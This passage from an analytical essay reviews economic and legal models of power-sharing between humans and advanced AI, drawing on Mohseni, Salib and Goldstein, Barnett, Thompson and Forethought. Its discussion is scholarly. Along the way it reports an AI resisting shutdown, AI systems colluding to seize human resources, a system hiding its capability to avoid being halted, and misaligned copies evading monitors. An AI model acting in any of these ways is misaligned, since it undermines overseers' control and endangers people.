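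People can also gain leverage by threatening damage. If 7 percent of the AI's output depends on them and they could destroy another 4 percent, the total of 11 percent is just enough to secure their tenth. But the AI would then be giving people more than they contribute and would be better off if they did not exist, so the arrangement would be closer to a truce than a partnership. The threat also weakens as the AI grows, since damage worth 10 units falls from a fifth of output to a fiftieth when output rises from 50 units to 500.

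Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the AI's alignment, which here means how much weight it gives their welfare compared with its own goal. Mohseni's formula gives the weight they would need from a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power. If *s* is 10 and the AI produces 10 units of its goal from each unit of resources, the required weight is 73 percent, and it rises to 96 percent if the AI produces 100 units. These percentages depend on the units chosen to measure the two payoffs, so the increase is more informative than the levels.

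That increase depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources keep becoming more valuable to it relative to their value to people. If human productivity also rose tenfold, the required weight would stay at 73 percent. Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, people can damage a smaller fraction of its output, people lose more from conflict, and the AI's bargaining power grows. He defends these assumptions but does not derive them from the model. He allows that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case the AI might never stop depending on people.

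The cutoff follows easily from the model's assumptions. How quickly AI will stop depending on people is still unknown, and it cannot be derived from the model.

### Rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about moderately powerful AI systems. Under current law AI systems are property, so a company can shut down or reprogram one whose goals it dislikes. A capable system would have reason to resist, and each side might do best by disabling the other first. A contract not to attack would not help, because the side attacked might not survive to sue. Nor could people credibly promise to respect a legal right not to be shut down as AI grew more capable.

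"AI Rights for Human Safety," by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue over injuries, as corporations already can. People might then offer computing power to AI systems in exchange for a cancer treatment. Courts could enforce each small bargain, and both sides could expect to gain more from all their future trade than from a war that ended it.

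Trade could sustain a settlement between people and a superintelligent AI only if people had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may, even if AI surpasses them at every task, because an AI could gain by leaving some work to them and spending its own time on something more valuable. Mohseni replies that people's contribution must be worth more than the share of resources they need. If millions of people offer the same work, the AI can also hire whoever accepts the least in return. Only a group that controls something scarce, such as the supply of computer chips, keeps its leverage, and everyone else depends on how that group treats them. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity.

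### Whether a stronger AI would have reason to harm people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett also favours legal rights for AI systems, which he thinks would give them less reason to hide their goals. In an exchange below the essay, Steven Byrnes objects that AI systems could gain by agreeing among themselves to take everything people own. As people lost the means to resist, AI systems would need to offer them less for their consent, and eventually almost nothing.

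Barnett replies that AI would probably create enough new wealth to leave people no worse off than they would have been without it. He also argues that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier but less useful, much as hunter-gatherers today rarely obstruct anyone else's goals. He accepts that people often harm wild animals incidentally, for example by clearing forests, but thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms protecting weaker agents, since each could later be weaker than newer systems.

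Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. Mohseni and Barnett therefore disagree about whether AI would want the same land, energy and materials as people. The comparison with hunter-gatherers does not support Barnett's view, because farmers and states took much of the hunter-gatherers' land without having any other quarrel with them.

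The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives a different reason for restraint: a ruler who expects to stay in power does better by taxing subjects than by robbing them. Suppose seizing everything brings the AI 10 units this year but only 1 a year afterwards, because people stop producing, while a tax brings 5 every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's income at more than about 56 percent of this year's. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In his view, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor escape to a rival AI.

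This argument depends on people producing more for the AI than it could get by replacing them. If its own machines could earn 6 units a year from the seized land and energy, the AI would gain more from seizure than from the tax, however patient it was. Thompson assumes that people will keep doing work that would waste the AI's time. He also acknowledges that a patient AI might enslave people and keep them healthy only because that raised their output. American slaveholders had a similar interest in the output of the people they enslaved, so a ruler's self-interest can keep subjects alive without leaving them any share of power.

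### Agreeing terms early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains why rivals might agree on shares before they know who will dominate. Its main example is the United States and China, not people and AI. In the example, the eventual winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Because each additional unit matters less to a side that already has many, each country would accept a guaranteed 100 units over an even chance of winning or losing, so both would prefer almost any division to the gamble. As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and the possible gains from an agreement shrink.

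The same figures can illustrate a bargain between people and an AI. The table shows the largest share the AI would concede, first if it values resources as the two countries do and then if it values every unit equally.

| AI's chance of dominating without an agreement | Extra units matter less and less to it | Every unit matters equally to it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 10% |
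| 99% | 9% | 1% |

People would have good reason to bargain early whether or not the AI's goals were insatiable, and more reason if they were. But whichever side became stronger would still have to keep the agreement. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow stronger at the same pace, so that no single violation would be decisive, or jointly build an AI system to enforce the terms. It is unsure whether these methods would work, and it worries that people would commit before understanding what they were giving up. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but it would let the stronger side rewrite the terms once the agreement ended.

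Mohseni likewise wants people to create ways of binding AI while they can still halt its development. Without a binding arrangement, people who expect worse terms later may halt development even when continuing could have benefited both sides. Such an arrangement is difficult to make because it has to bind an AI that may later be intelligent enough to get around it.

### Differences from the historical cases

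The speed and possible size of the shift make a lasting settlement harder than in Lebanon or Cyprus. But governments could try to limit the development of AI, whereas no government could cap a community's birth rate as part of a power-sharing agreement. Like a census that decides seats, a limit tied to measured capability can give those being measured a reason to distort the result. Mohseni shows that even a well-aligned system might have reason to hide its ability if people would halt any system they found to be highly capable. Better measurement, which Goldstein recommends, would therefore work best if people did not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

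Developers can also copy AI systems at will, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have explored what this would mean for societies that include digital minds. Copying creates a problem for Goldstein's proposal of citizenship. If a country had 100 million human voters and 1 million AI voters, and the number of AI voters doubled every month, they would outnumber the humans after seven months. A self-adjusting rule would give the AI systems control almost at once, while a fixed quota would protect people only as long as the AI systems had reason to respect it.

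Human leaders cannot ensure that their successors share their intentions. Copying a well-aligned AI system exactly can help developers avoid this problem, but the copies may later diverge. In Mohseni's model, versions of an AI that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Suppose aligned versions leave 10 percent of their resources to people, while monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take 15 percent of their resources. Misaligned versions then lose an average of 7.5 percent, less than aligned versions give up, so they spread. Taking 30 percent would raise the average loss to 15 percent and stop misaligned versions from spreading while they were rare. If the monitors were AI systems from the same population, even this penalty would fail to stop the spread once more than a third of them were misaligned.

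People would also have no stronger guarantor against an AI that could defeat every state. An AI might enforce the settlement, but people would then depend on that AI's alignment. The lack of a reliable guarantor makes a lasting agreement less likely, though perhaps by less than it seems, given how Cyprus's guarantors behaved.

It is also unclear who the parties would be. The AI side could be one system, many copies acting together or a group of AI-run corporations, and Goldstein thinks his argument covers all of these. There may be nobody who can sign an agreement for all the AI systems. Divisions among them could help people if rival systems competed for human labour or limited one another's power, and Goldstein suggests varying their designs to make it harder for them to join forces. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it, and the problem looks more like the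 historical ones.

The difference that most favours people is that they can influence what the other party wants. Greek Cypriots could not choose the aims of Turkish Cypriot leaders, but developers train AI systems and can try to make human welfare one of the systems' goals. A system that cared enough about people would leave them a good share even if it no longer needed them. Alignment could therefore substitute for the leverage that weaker groups have relied on, but only if the training works. An AI might learn to value something that only tends to accompany human welfare, such as people's approval, and Mohseni shows that this would reduce the share it left them.
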